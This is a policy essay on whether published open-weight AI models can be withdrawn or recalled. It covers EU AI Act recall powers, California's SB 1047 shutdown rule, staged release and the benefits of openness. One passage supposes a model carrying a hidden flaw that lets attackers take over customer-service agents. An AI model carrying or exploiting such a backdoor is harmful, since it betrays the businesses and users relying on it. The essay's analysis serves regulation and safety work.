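The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that a "wholesale rollback" of weights is impossible once the public can download them. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove a model, which makes copies harder to find and is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". But motivated people can get the model if anyone has saved it or uploaded it elsewhere.

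Bengio and colleagues cite one source for the effect on casual users and don't estimate how many people removal would stop. The count by 10a Labs offers some indirect support. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models without safeguards, and the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the main surge in the supply of such models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install. If so, removing a model from the most convenient sources could reduce its use considerably, even if copies remained elsewhere.

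Removal should also work better for very large models. NTIA points out that these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more effective. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs 13 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with seven billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Most people who wanted to run the larger model would have to rent computers, and cloud companies could refuse to run it after receiving a notice.

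Cloud companies can easily remove a recalled model from the models they offer. They would find it much harder to detect one that a customer has uploaded to a rented machine, because they don't normally inspect what customers run. A state or a well-funded criminal group could also buy its own hardware. Still, the strongest models tend to be large, so removal may be most effective for some of the models that matter most. It is least effective for small models. 10a Labs found that 41% of the models and copies it examined had between three and eight billion weights.

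Businesses are probably the easiest holders to reach. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase all use Chinese open-weight models, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Companies like these have lawyers and reputations to protect, so they would probably delete a model if a regulator told them to. How much this would help depends on the reason for the recall. If the model could help terrorists, deleting it from a travel company's servers would do very little. But if it had a hidden flaw that let attackers take over customer-service agents, these companies could be victims themselves and would want to replace it. That would be like recalling faulty cars, except that the developer usually has no list of owners.

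The UK AI Security Institute recommends withdrawing a harmful model and replacing it with a safer version. Stopping downloads slows the spread, and a good replacement gives people a reason to abandon the old model. This should work on businesses that want the best available model, but not on people who want the dangerous ability the new version lacks.

The institute's researchers think it matters more to filter harmful material out of the training data and to give auditors full access to the model, so that they can test what it does after someone has tampered with it. Developers have to take both measures before release. The institute describes its ratings as best guesses. It also helped carry out the Deep Ignorance research on filtering. Rosati and colleagues have since questioned how much protection filtering can guarantee. The case for audits seems stronger, because auditors can try the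 same fine-tuning that an attacker would.

### The EU's power to demand a recall

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines *withdrawal* as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while *recall* concerns systems that users already have. For released weights, withdrawal would mean closing the download page, and recall would mean trying to deal with copies that people have already downloaded. Both definitions refer to AI systems, such as chatbots, and not to the models inside them.

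The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the power over models. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
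- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The EU AI Act doesn't define the recall of a model, so the Commission would probably borrow its definition for AI systems. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, but not before it can ask for a recall. A court would presumably still want strong evidence that a recall was necessary.

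A provider that refuses such a request can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recital of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes these requests as a way to enforce compliance. Before making one, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

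Providers also normally have the right to at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. This is reasonable for a hosted model but awkward for a published one, because users would download it another 1.4 million times in those two weeks at gpt-oss-120b's average rate. The authority can act sooner in urgent cases, and it could ask the provider to suspend downloads while they talk.

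The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It does not appear to have demanded a withdrawal or recall. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes its first formal step, on 29 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned their training data and copyright. In September the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

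The Commission may also have political reasons for caution. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, but also that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a large fine for Google. Recalling an American model would probably provoke a bigger dispute, so the Commission may prefer to negotiate binding promises.

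### Whom an order would reach

Suppose a Canadian company publishes the weights of a powerful model. Six months later, the Commission decides that the model makes attacks on power grids much easier and asks the company to recall it.

The rules apply to the Canadian company even though it gives the model away, because they cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The company could close its download page, switch off any version it hosts, warn the users it knows about and ask other sites to delete their copies. It can't delete files from strangers' computers, but a recall is a measure that *aims* to disable a system, so the company would presumably comply by making a serious attempt. If it ignored the request and had no business in Europe, the Commission might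 struggle to collect a fine.

A developer that has licensed the public to redistribute its model can't easily use copyright to make other people take their copies down. Meta could invoke copyright against copies of LLaMA because it had never given the public permission to share them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, by contrast, came with the MIT License, which lets anyone use and redistribute it.

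Article 93 applies to providers and doesn't mention hosting sites, though a site might remove the model under its own rules. The Commission could also try the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which hosts must deal with reports of illegal content. It seems untested whether a copy of a recalled model would count as illegal content.

The EU's response to non-consensual intimate images is a partial precedent. A ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading. The Commission did not order any removals, but its questions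 show how it can put pressure on distributors as well as developers. But removing an app doesn't remove the model behind it. When South Korea temporarily pulled DeepSeek's chatbot from its app stores, anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's weights could still use them.

A German bank that runs the Canadian model for its own staff isn't the provider either, so a request under Article 93 wouldn't bind it. National authorities have separate powers over high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Article 83* page explains that these authorities can have a system recalled or withdrawn if its provider doesn't correct formal failings, such as missing documentation. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the bank's decision would depend mostly on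 its own caution and other legal duties. If it had built a product on the model, it could also complain to the AI Office about the Canadian company.

The authorities can't enforce a recall against the anonymous holder in practice, because they don't know who she is. The recall may not legally cover her either. The Act's definition of recall covers systems supplied to "deployers", and somebody who uses AI only for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer. If she attacks a power grid, the police can arrest her and seize her computer under ordinary criminal law, without relying on the recall.

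### California's shutdown bill

California came close to adopting a narrower rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they could carry out a "full shutdown". This would have covered training, the model and any modified versions, but only those that the developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights would have needed to be able to stop its own copies, but would not have broken the rule if other people kept theirs running. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

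This limit made the duty possible to meet, but it also meant the duty applied only to models in the developer's custody. Another part of the bill, which mattered more for open-weight models, would have forbidden developers to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

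The EU's power covers more copies than California's would have, because the Commission can act after a developer has published the weights. But the Commission can realistically demand only that the developer try to recall them, whereas California would have required a shutdown that worked for the copies it covered.

SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to build a shutdown mechanism. According to Soares, US lawmakers proposed such a "kill switch" again in 2026. For published weights, a kill-switch law would need either the same limit as SB 1047 or a lock that holders couldn't remove. Nobody has yet built such a lock for open-weight models.

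### Releasing in stages

If a developer can't take weights back, it has a strong reason to learn as much as possible before publishing them. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer gives people partial access first and watches for unexpected uses. For example, it could:

1. offer the model over a network;
2. let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own computers;
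3. give the weights to selected researchers;
4. publish the weights.

The developer can reverse either of the first two stages in an afternoon. LLaMA leaked at the third stage, when researchers receive the weights, even though that stage looks like another cautious step. A developer that sends weights to hundreds of researchers should probably assume that they will become public. Letting the researchers study the weights on computers that the developer controls would be safer.

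Suppose 5% of new models have a serious danger that the developer missed in its own tests, and that a three-month hosted trial would reveal it in 60% of those cases. The trial would cut the share of models published with such a danger from 5% to 2% (5% × 0.4), but it would also delay the other 95% by three months. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the value of waiting depends on how much a hosted trial can reveal. Three months may also be too short. NTIA quotes the researcher Irene Solaiman, who writes that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

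*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making each step towards openness depend on evidence that the model is safe. It notes that there is no common standard for this, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The main practical objection to staging is that a developer that waits six months may reduce the overall danger very little if a competitor is about to publish a similar model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. NTIA therefore considers *marginal risk*, which is how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technologies that people already have. It also says that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release one more.

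Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% compared with the one before, every developer can say that its contribution was minor. Together they raise the risk by 1.05^10 − 1, or about 63%. A fairer test would compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest competitor.

### What openness is worth

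Permanent release also has large benefits. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which most universities, small companies and poorer countries can't afford. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let these groups adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own devices without sending private data to anyone. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that the developer missed, although they may not find them.

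This is difficult to value. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP worldwide in the long run. They acknowledge that neither figure measures open-weight models. The evidence on price is better. Straight Arrow reports that Chinese open-weight models cost companies 60–90% less to run than American alternatives.

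Some users benefit from the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Fable 5's customers lost access to it for 19 days because a government objected, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep working through such a dispute. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to analyse the break-in at its site after hosted models blocked the work. Nvidia similarly argues for an alliance with 36 other companies on the grounds that open tools help industries avoid "single points of failure". The argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives, but Nvidia has an interest in the success of open-weight models because it sells the chips that run them and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

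Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Özcan and colleagues say that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety, because newer models are more capable.

Supporters and critics of openness disagree partly about how well anyone can judge a model before release. NTIA observes that most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released, so evidence that a model should be restricted may come too late to restrict it. Supporters can reply that there would be much less of this research without open models. Giving auditors full access before publication would partly address both concerns, though it would delay release somewhat. For a model that adds little to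 what people can already do, the benefits of openness probably justify a permanent release. If auditors find that a fine-tuned version could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer should not release the weights, because no later recall could reliably keep them from the people most likely to use them that way.
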